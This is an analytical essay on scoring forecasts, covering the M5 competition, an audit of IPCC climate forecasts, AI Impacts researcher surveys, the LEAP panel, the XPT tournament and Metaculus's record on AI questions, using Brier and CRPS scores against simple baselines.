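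The best M5 entry was 22.4% more accurate than the best statistical benchmark, with larger gains at the higher levels, according to Rahul's (2020) notes on the organisers' award event, *M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony*. Machine-learning methods won clearly, which *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) describes as a reversal of the earlier competitions. But the organisers, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), reported in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that only 7.5% of the teams beat the best benchmark, an automatically chosen form of exponential smoothing. Someone who had to pick an entry before seeing the results would usually have done better with the benchmark. The winner's margin therefore shows what is possible but is little guide to how a typical sophisticated method will perform.

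### Grading the method before the outcome

All of these evaluations need outcomes. When outcomes are decades away, an evaluator can instead do a procedural audit, which examines how the forecasters worked. In the best-known attempt, *Global Warming*, Green and Armstrong (2007) graded the long-range temperature forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, against 140 forecasting principles. Examples are "keep forecasting methods simple" and "provide full disclosure of methods".

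Two researchers independently rated the chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report that assesses climate models against a set of forecasting principles, on a scale from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). They judged 127 principles relevant and found enough information to rate 89. By their count, the chapter violated 72 of those, 60 of them clearly. They gave most weight to four principles: check whether any method can beat a naive forecast, keep methods simple, do not build a model by fitting it to past data, and measure errors on data not used to build the model. They concluded that the IPCC's forecasts were not scientific and that a forecast of no change in temperature would be better.

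Gavin (2007) replied in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, that IPCC projections had already done better than a no-change forecast. He said modellers had also tested their models on out-of-sample data, for example by forecasting the effects of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in advance and by simulating ancient climates. He added that Green and Armstrong had apparently read only one chapter and consulted none of the roughly 20 climate modelling groups.

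The reply was right about the forecast. The world has continued to warm since 2007, so the no-change forecast has been less accurate than the forecasts that failed the audit. A low grade for procedure is therefore poor evidence that a forecast is wrong. The physics behind climate models gave a reason to expect warming, and the checklist had no good way to take that into account.

The grading had weaknesses of its own. By Green and Armstrong's account, only 31 of the 140 principles had strong empirical support, yet a tally of violations gives them all equal weight. The two raters gave almost identical average scores, −1.37 and −1.35, but both had helped to develop the checklist. They asked others to repeat the audit, and nobody had done so by publication. Some principles also conflict with good practice in other fields. One prohibits comparing methods by root mean square error, which weather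 centres do every year.

Still, several of their requests were reasonable. They wanted the IPCC to compare its long-range methods with a naive forecast using "successive updating", and to publish the results. In this procedure, the forecaster hides the later years, forecasts them, then moves the starting point forward and repeats. This rolling-origin test measures actual forecast errors without waiting for new data. They also published their ratings so that others could dispute them line by line. A procedural audit is most useful as a list of specific omissions that the forecaster can correct. Cramer and colleagues used a checklist for epidemic forecasting in this way, to decide what to report about their own study.

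### What carries over to AI

Weather, epidemic and sales forecasters repeat nearly the same task many times. A prediction of when AI will first do some job has only one outcome, which may be ten years away and isn't enough to separate skill from luck. A rolling-origin test can partly replace repetition for a mechanical method such as a trend line. It doesn't work for human judgement, because people already know what happened.

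These fields also measure something stable. A kilowatt-hour was the same in 2021 as in 2008, and ECMWF can follow one measure of its forecasts back to 1981. An AI benchmark can stop being informative within a few years, once the best systems get nearly everything right, and its successor uses different tasks. As the death counts show, an imperfect measure can still be used to check forecasts if the rules name a source, a version and a date, but no rule can turn results on two benchmarks into one series.

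Finally, somebody in these fields is paid to keep the records. EIA is a government agency. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes a committee of member states' representatives that discusses the yearly evaluation. AI predictions mostly come from separate groups and individuals, who choose whether to revisit them, and those whose predictions failed have the least reason to do so.

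Much of the method does not depend on these advantages. Anyone can write resolution criteria, archive a dated forecast, check it for coherence and produce a baseline. It would help to keep one simple method unchanged and apply it to every new set of AI questions, as ECMWF does with ERA5. That method's score would show whether a year was easy or hard to predict.

Proper scores can be used even on a handful of forecasts. An audit of a few dozen AI forecasts could show whether most of them erred in the same direction, as the solar projections did, but it could not reliably rank the forecasters.

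## Surveys that ask AI researchers when machines will match people

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will match people. Most of the dates the researchers gave are decades away, so nobody can score them yet. But AI Impacts worded the question differently for randomly chosen groups, so readers can already check whether the answers agree. Enough time has also passed to score some of the surveys' short-term questions.

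AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in 2026. The organisers invite people who have recently published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they wrote to about 20,000 researchers for the 2023 survey, and 15% took part. They paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that people worried about AI risk would not be much more likely to answer. They also had test respondents think aloud while answering, to learn how people understood the questions.

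The best-known result comes from two questions. The first is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is about "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50%, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

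| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

### Tasks against occupations

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation that way too. The probability for occupations should therefore be at least as high as the probability for tasks at any date, and it could be higher because some tasks belong to no occupation. The date for occupations should be the same or earlier, but in all three surveys it was more than 60 years later.

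The clash runs through the whole 2023 forecast. The 10% and 50% rows come from Grace and colleagues, and the 20% and 80% rows from a reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Probability | Every task by | Every occupation by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 |

In 2051, for example, the forecast gives machines a more than 50% chance of doing every task but only a 20% chance of doing every occupation.

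In 2023, 1,714 respondents got the question about tasks and 774 different respondents got the one about occupations, so nobody contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts chose the groups at random, so each represents the same population, and a reader can work out the minimum share of researchers who would have contradicted themselves if they had answered both. Adamczewski gives the unprocessed answers of those who were asked to name a year. At least 85% of the people asked about tasks put the 50% date within 50 years, and at least half of the people asked about occupations put it 70 or more years away. These shares add up to 135%, so, sampling error aside, at least 35% of AI researchers would have given both answers, which cannot both be right.

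Another defence is that medians can be inconsistent even when each person's forecasts are consistent. This does happen with totals. Suppose three people forecast how many problems AI will solve in each half of a test. The first forecasts 10 and 50, the second 50 and 10, and the third 10 and 10, so their totals are 60, 60 and 20. The median forecast is 10 for each half but 60 for the whole test.

If every respondent expects all occupations to be automatable no later than all tasks, the median date for occupations cannot be later than the median date for tasks. Anyone who expects all tasks to be automatable by 2047, for example, also expects all occupations to be automatable by then. At least half the group expects all tasks to be automatable by the median date for tasks, so at least half expects the same of all occupations by that date. Averaging probabilities, as AI Impacts does, also preserves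 this order. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers before averaging, but the curves did not create the gap between tasks and occupations, because the unprocessed medians have it too. When people gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median was 50% for all tasks within 40 years and 10% for all occupations within 50 years.

The questions did differ in other ways. Only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a disaster could coherently give a lower probability for occupations, but the disaster would have to be very likely to explain the gap between the two median answers just mentioned. A 50% chance if science continues is compatible with an overall chance of 10% only if the chance of science continuing is 20% or less, which few researchers are likely to have believed.

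The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date, 2116, by saying that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". AI Impacts told respondents the opposite in its question. In the preprint of the survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some respondents may still have read the question as requiring deployment. If so, 2116 is partly a forecast of economic deployment, which AI Impacts didn't ask about.

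The order of the questions may have mattered as well. Before giving a date for all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, close to the respondents' own. Thinking about hard cases may make automating every occupation look harder. People who skipped this step may have given dates that were too early, or the step may have made the others too pessimistic. The survey can't separate these explanations, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap.

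AI Impacts deserves credit for finding the problem. Most surveys ask a question once, in one form, and so can never show that a different form would have moved the answer by 69 years. But the gap has rarely reached the public. Adamczewski found that the dates for tasks have been reported far more widely than those for occupations. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the organisers led with a date of 2059 and admitted that it "biasedly" left out the answers about occupations. (They later corrected 2059 to 2060 after small changes to their code and data cleaning.)

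Adamczewski's remedy is to merge the two questions into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This makes the forecast coherent and leaves less room for choosing the more convenient date, but 2073 is a compromise between two groups of answers, and few people may hold it. Adamczewski also recommends showing how much researchers disagree. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. On occupations, for 2080 and 2100, many people gave a probability near zero and many others gave one near 100%, so an average of 50% can come from a group in which hardly anyone thinks the chances are even.

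### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied how people stated their forecasts. Half the respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and said how many years it would take to reach each. The other half were given periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and stated a probability for each. A coherent person's answers would match across the two formats, so someone who puts the 50% date 20 years away would also give a 50% probability within 20 years.

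In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents asked to name years gave machines a 50% chance of matching people at all tasks within 17 years, while those asked to name probabilities put that point 34 years away. AI Impacts gives the two groups equal weight because, as Grace and colleagues write, nobody knows which wording produces more accurate forecasts. The published year of 2047 lies between the two groups' dates.

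The effect appears on easier questions too. About 85% of the people who named years thought the work of retail salespeople had at least an even chance of being automatable by 2043, but only about half of those who named probabilities did.

The most widely reported change in the surveys is that the expected date for machines to match people at all tasks moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The choice of wording moved the date by more than that, 17 years. Still, the change between surveys is probably real, because AI Impacts used both wordings in both years. Even the slower 2023 answer, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. The surveys are better evidence of the direction in which opinion moved than of the year in which machines will match people.

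Other evidence points to loosely held opinions. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey that included some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, the opposite direction from the later drop. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extending that rate gives a median of 19 years to reach that level, whereas asking directly gave 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations.

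### How the short-term milestones turned out

The 2016 survey included 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. The writer Scott Alexander graded the forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023 and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". He counted six milestones that came before the experts' median date and six that came after it or were overdue. The experts had put the history essay in 2023, which was exactly right by Alexander's grading. Only Angry Birds fell outside the range between the experts' 10% and 90% dates.

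If as many milestones arrive before their median forecast dates as after, that is a sign of calibration, but it doesn't show whether the experts could tell which milestones would come sooner. A milestone has a forecast probability of 50% at its median date, and a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Even a perfect set of medians therefore scores no better than a coin toss when each milestone is scored at its own median date. To test whether the experts got the order right, an evaluator has to score all the forecasts at the same date.

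Alexander's table of median dates is enough for a rough version of that test. Assume that each milestone has the same chance of arriving in every year, set so that it reaches 50% at the experts' median date. A milestone with a median of 2026, ten years after the survey, then has a 38% chance of arriving within seven years, by 2023. Poker, with a median of 2019, has an 80% chance, and proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, with a median of 2066, has 9%. Scored against Alexander's grades, the 32 forecasts get this result:

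| Forecast | Brier score if 11 milestones had arrived | Brier score if 9 had arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 experts | 0.221 | 0.206 |
| 50% for every milestone | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| The share that arrived (34% or 28%), for every milestone | 0.226 | 0.202 |

The experts beat the coin toss by 12% to 18%. They did about as well as someone who knew how many milestones would arrive but not which ones. No real forecaster knew that number in 2016, so the last row is a demanding baseline. Even so, the experts succeeded mostly by judging the overall pace correctly, and they were much worse at predicting which tasks would be easy. The assumption of a constant yearly chance is crude, and a score that used each milestone's 10% and 90% dates could be somewhat different.

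The table has two columns because Alexander's grades are inconsistent. He counts building a video from a new camera angle and transcribing accented speech as achieved in his table for the 2016 survey, but as not yet achieved in his table for 2022. These two changes are enough to move the experts from just ahead of the last row to just behind it. The survey had no written rules for deciding when a machine transcribes speech "as well as a human", so careful judges can disagree.

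AI Impacts asked about the same milestones in 2022, and those forecasts did badly. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived before their median dates and none arrived late, though none could have been late by 2023 because the earliest median was 2024. Eight of the nine arrived before the date by which the experts had given them a 10% chance of arriving. If the 32 forecasts had been calibrated, about three milestones should have arrived that early.

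Some of the milestones had already been met before the survey. An AI system called Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 experts predicted this for 2027. The organisers had left such items in to keep the survey identical, and respondents may have assumed they had misunderstood the question. That cannot explain the forecasts for five other milestones, which the experts had put between four and ten years away. In the view of Alexander's judges, ChatGPT met all five about three months after the survey closed. The five are weak evidence individually because a single product met them all at once.

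Alexander's explanation is that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right, so they put a task that seems hard but possible "about six years away" regardless of when they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone date moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had kept the distance constant. Forecasts made this way look good when milestones happen to arrive after about the usual number of years, as they did after 2016, and then fail when progress speeds up.

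### Scoring a date: the Millennium Prize problems

The surveys also asked when AI would be able to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance of this within 27 years, or by about 2050. The median in the December 2024 survey was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day.

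Treated as a single-date forecast, 2054 was 28 years too late, so its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is 28 years. But each respondent gave three points of a distribution. For a distribution, the CRPS sums over time the squared probability the forecast gave to the wrong outcome, which is that the event had already happened for dates before it, and that it was still to come for dates after it.

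The illustrative example below uses a forecast with a median of 2054 and, again, the same chance in every year, about 2.3%. A real respondent's distribution could have another shape. The event counts as happening at the end of 2026.

| End of year | Forecast chance that AI has done it | Has it? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | No | 0.00 |
| 2026 | 5% | Yes | 0.91 |
| 2030 | 13% | Yes | 0.76 |
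| 2040 | 31% | Yes | 0.48 |
| 2054 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| 2084 | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |

Adding up the squared error over all the years, including those between the rows, gives a CRPS of 19.7 years. Nearly all of it comes from the years after 2026, for which the forecaster thought the problem would probably still be unsolved. Nobody has to wait for those years to calculate the score, because once the event has happened, its status in 2040 and 2084 is known.

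Other forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecast | CRPS in years |
|---|---|
| Exactly 2054 | 28.0 |
| Median 2054, bell-shaped, standard deviation 10 years | 22.4 |
| Median 2054, constant yearly chance | 19.7 |
| Median 2040, constant yearly chance | 9.7 |

Admitting uncertainty cuts the error by up to 30% here, and moving the median 14 years earlier halves the remaining error, so a wide distribution cannot make up for being badly placed.

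The exact resolution date hardly matters, because either of two alternatives would change the score by about a year or less. Todd reports that OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. A judge could also argue for a date in 2025, because AI Impacts defines a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could make AI do it within a year. A strict judge might also object that Alpöge guided the early part of the work. The question needed a rule about human help, because without one a closer forecast could have led to a dispute.

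A single event is weak evidence about the other 38 tasks in the survey, especially if it stands out because it happened so early. Judging by Angry Birds in 2023 would have given the opposite impression. An audit would score all 39 tasks at a date fixed beforehand. AI Impacts has made this easier than most forecasters do, because its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the anonymised answers. An auditor should score individuals on those answers, not on the fitted curves. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such distortions barely affect the average, but they would change that person's score.

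The forecast also needs a baseline. Alexander mentions "Platt's Law", the observation that people tend to put transformative AI about 30 years in the future whenever they are asked. The December 2024 median was 30 years away, so on this question the survey did no better than someone who answered "30 years" without thinking about mathematics.

### A panel that answers every month

The AI Impacts surveys mostly reach different people each time, so they can't be used to tell which individuals forecast well. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to fix this. Since June 2025, the institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, people from AI companies and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. It asks them for reasons as well as numbers. Some questions are about benchmark results due within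 a year or two, and others are about 2040 or later.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, covers 339 experts. They gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem, a wording that avoids the argument about human help. The event has happened, so the forecast's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The constant-chance version of the AI Impacts forecast gives 31% by 2040 and scores 0.48. The panel did better, but it had an easier event to forecast and about half a year more information. Its members also disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least 81%, which scores 0.04 or better, and the bottom quarter gave 30% or less, which scores 0.49 or worse.

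The deadline in a yes-or-no question can determine how well a forecaster scores. Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, gave the achievement a 7% chance by December 2027, which scores 0.86. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa on the forecasting site Metaculus, had a deadline of July 2025. The site's forecasters gave it 1%, the achievement didn't happen in time, and they scored an almost perfect 0.0001. Yet one person could, without contradiction, give a 1% chance by mid-2025, 7% by the end of 2027 and 60% by 2040. To test whether someone understood the pace of progress, an organiser should ask for probabilities at several deadlines, or for a whole distribution, and fix the scoring before any of the deadlines pass.

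LEAP's longest-range question concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April and May 2026 the panel estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means an AI system on sale that costs no more than five times as much as human labour and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median estimate of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. If a majority does come to agree, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

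The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, but the heading above the result in the institute's own post omits that condition. The experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, so their overall chance by 2050 is 40%. Their conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, which makes 60% overall, so their overall chance passes 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the product of two questions' medians need not equal the median of the products. The defence that failed for tasks and occupations is fair here.

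The resolution criteria also have problems. A vote avoids tying the question to a benchmark that may be obsolete by 2050, but it makes the outcome depend on who is on the panel, and the institute has planned LEAP for only three years. The post also gives two definitions. A footnote describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" is looser than 90% in every occupation, so a judge could reach different verdicts under the two definitions.

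The LEAP and AI Impacts results also appear inconsistent with each other. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows the system to cost more than a human, so AGI should arrive no later than machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. But the LEAP experts' conditional median is 2050, which is later than the 2047 in AI Impacts' 2023 survey for every task. This doesn't prove that any respondent was inconsistent, because the two projects surveyed different populations and LEAP also requires a product on sale and a majority vote. However, it is a reason not to draw a trend line through the two projects' results.

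The first LEAP report also presented one answer incorrectly. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

In November 2025, Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed, and that 23% of the panel will vote for rapid progress and most of the others for moderate. This expert should answer 23%, but sees no chance that rapid progress will win the vote. Another expert may expect a unanimous panel and give a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid".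 This expert's average forecast of the vote share is also 23%, but only in this second case is the number also the probability of the scenario. Readers can't tell from the answers alone which kind of expert gave them.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended treating the answers as probabilities. Murphy argued that settling a question by the panel's later judgement is an established method and lets the organisers reward accurate answers. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but an expected share of votes is still not a probability. By 2 December the institute had changed the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

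Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the "slow" scenario included AI that can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and respondents could not choose anything slower. Murphy replied that anyone expecting less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Neither could show how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers, because every respondent saw the same three. Giving a random half of the panel a "slow" scenario with less progress would have measured this effect, as AI Impacts measured the effect of asking about tasks rather than occupations. Murphy said LEAP was including tests of wording and would publish the results.

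## The 2022 forecasting tournament scored against simple rules

Three years before LEAP began, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It brought together 169 people and asked 172 questions about dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. In September 2025 the institute published an audit of the 38 questions that had resolved by then. The audit compared the forecasts with two simple baselines, and individual forecasters failed to beat either.

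The tournament's participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar (2023) in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* From June to October 2022 they worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and writing out their reasons. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

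The experts came from several fields, and few of them answered as AI specialists. Hadshar reports that five AI experts answered one of the main questions about AGI and nine answered another, so the median on the first is one person's answer. According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, so those who stayed may differ from those who signed up.

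### What the audit found

The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Some answers were in dollars and others in tonnes or percentages, so an evaluator can't simply average the errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports accuracy in standard deviations instead.

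Standardising a score means comparing a forecaster with other people who answered the same question. Suppose participants missed a price by $3 on average, and their errors had a standard deviation of $1. Someone who missed it by $2 did one standard deviation better than average, and an evaluator can combine that figure with the same person's results on other questions. A standardised score measures how a forecaster did relative to the group, not whether the group was accurate, so a forecast can score well and still be badly wrong.

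Baselines fill that gap. The institute used two, no change and the recent trend. For a yes-or-no event, no change means that what has not happened will continue not to happen. These are the main results:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Most accurate against least accurate group of participants | 0.18 standard deviations apart, not statistically significant |
| Educated members of the public against the median participant | 1.82 standard deviations worse |
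| Individual participants against no change | Did not beat it |
| Individual participants against the trend | Did not beat it |
| Median forecast against individual participants | About 1 standard deviation better |
| Median forecast against no change | Weak evidence that it was better |
| Median forecast against the trend | No evidence that it was better |

If accuracy follows a bell curve, 0.18 standard deviations is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, so superforecasters and experts were nearly equally accurate. Taking the median improved accuracy by one standard deviation, the distance from the 50th percentile to the 84th.

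Combining forecasts helps because it cancels errors that differ from person to person, though it can't remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores average 0.13, while their average forecast of 30% scores 0.09. If it does happen, the figures are 0.53 and 0.49. The average forecast does better by 0.04 either way, which is the variance of the two forecasts. A median isn't guaranteed to improve the score, but it usually brings a similar benefit.

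Superforecasters and experts both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so a forecast of zero would have been closer than either. Both groups also underestimated the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

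The Forecasting Research Institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A different mix of questions could have produced a different winner. The no-change rule would have done badly on AI benchmarks. The best score on a benchmark can't fall, so no change is the lowest sensible forecast, and the results were higher than participants expected. A baseline could miss by even more than the participants did on AI questions and still win overall, because most of the 38 questions were about other things. Scoring the AI questions separately against a trend would be a better test of AI forecasting than the pooled result is.

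### The four AI questions

The audit's most striking AI result comes from four questions. Three were about benchmarks. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The institute reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

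| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The average probability given to the actual outcome is easy to understand, but it is not a proper score, because a forecaster can expect to do better by exaggerating, as with absolute error. Suppose she believes that slow progress has a 50% chance, moderate progress 30% and fast progress 20%. If she reports those numbers, her expected score is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If she claims to be certain of slow progress, it is 0.50.

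Benchmark scores raise another difficulty because they are numbers, and an evaluator has to turn a number into an event before it can have a probability. One way is to use the probability a forecaster gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, but then a forecaster who was certain of 100 when the result was 85 gets full marks despite being 15 points too high. Another way is to use the probability given to a range around the actual score, but then widening the range raises everyone's marks. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids both problems by using the whole forecast distribution and penalising misses in either direction.

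Proper scores can still be used to test whether the ranking of the two groups depends on the averaging. If each percentage in the table is treated as a forecast of a yes-or-no event that happened, the experts' mean Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Their mean logarithmic scores are 1.55 and 2.60. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25 and 0.69, much better than either group, but the experts still score better than the superforecasters. This calculation also defines the events after the results are known, so it supports the ranking more than the exact size of the gap.

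The four results are also far from independent. The same advances in language models raised scores on all three benchmarks, and progress in mathematical reasoning helped with both MATH and the Olympiad. How surprised the superforecasters should have been depends heavily on this. If the four outcomes were independent, their combined probability was

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000. If one underlying cause drove all four, the combined probability could have been as high as the smallest of them, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts the two figures are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. A 1-in-32,000 surprise would discredit a forecaster's whole view of AI. A 1-in-12 surprise is unremarkable.

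There is therefore good evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI progress between 2022 and 2025, but much weaker evidence that AI experts are generally better at forecasting AI. The experts may have understood the field better, or they may simply have been more optimistic about technology. That optimism would have helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen and carbon capture, where their medians were further from the truth than the superforecasters'.

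Superforecasters earned their name on different kinds of questions. Organisers identified them by their rank at the end of a forecasting season, which lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). According to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), those questions were mostly about near-term geopolitics, and question writers chose events that they thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the programme's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups. This strong record provides little evidence about whether events that superforecasters give a 2.3% chance happen about 2.3% of the time.

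### How many questions an audit needs

To compare two forecasters, an evaluator can subtract one Brier score from the other on every question they both answered and average the differences. The number of independent questions needed is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

where d is the true gap between the forecasters and s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. For a gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.15, n is 21², or about 440. The figure of 350 that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated for the same gap corresponds to a slightly smaller standard deviation, about 0.13.

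Turned around, the formula gives the smallest gap that an audit of a given size has an 80% chance of finding:

| Independent questions | Smallest gap in Brier score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 |
| 38 | 0.07 |
| 96 | 0.04 |
| 441 | 0.02 |

Gaps near the bottom of the table are realistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.103 for the best language models on its leaderboard, a difference of 0.017. With the same standard deviation, detecting a gap that small would take about 610 questions. An audit of 38 questions could easily miss it. The near-tie between superforecasters and experts in the XPT therefore shows that neither group was far better, but they could still have differed by enough to matter over hundreds of forecasts.

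Metaculus faced the same limit when it compared ten professional forecasters with the best AI forecasting bot at the end of 2024. The professionals did better on a weighted set of 96 questions, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the two were equally good. Metaculus had published its method before the outcomes were known and reported the result as not significant, as an audit should when a result falls just short of significance.

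Dependence between questions makes the shortage worse. If the differences on any two questions have an average correlation of r, then n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the four AI questions are worth 1.6. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 38 questions to about 8, and 441 to just under 10. At that correlation no number of questions can be worth more than 10, so an organiser gains more from questions about different subjects, or from different years, which bring the correlation down.

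### Metaculus's record on AI

Metaculus has far more forecasts than the XPT, though not many more resolved AI questions. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (Metaculus, 2023) scored two combined forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about quantities or dates. The "community prediction" is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The "Metaculus prediction" gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result away from 50%.

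| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The baseline is 50% for each yes-or-no question and an even spread over the permitted range for each of the rest. The community prediction has a skill relative to this baseline of 1 − 0.207/0.25 = 0.17 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.44 on the rest. The analysts rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1 so that questions about dollars and years could count equally.

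Metaculus published these figures to rebut a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance", which was based on a score of 0.237 for a smaller set of questions. Its rebuttal included a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, so that events it rated at 70% happened 70% of the time. Even then, the community would score worse than 0.207 on 64 questions like these nearly a quarter of the time. A mediocre Brier score can therefore come from hard questions and bad luck. Metaculus was right that the record does not show that forecasters were guessing, but the record is also too uncertain to show much skill.

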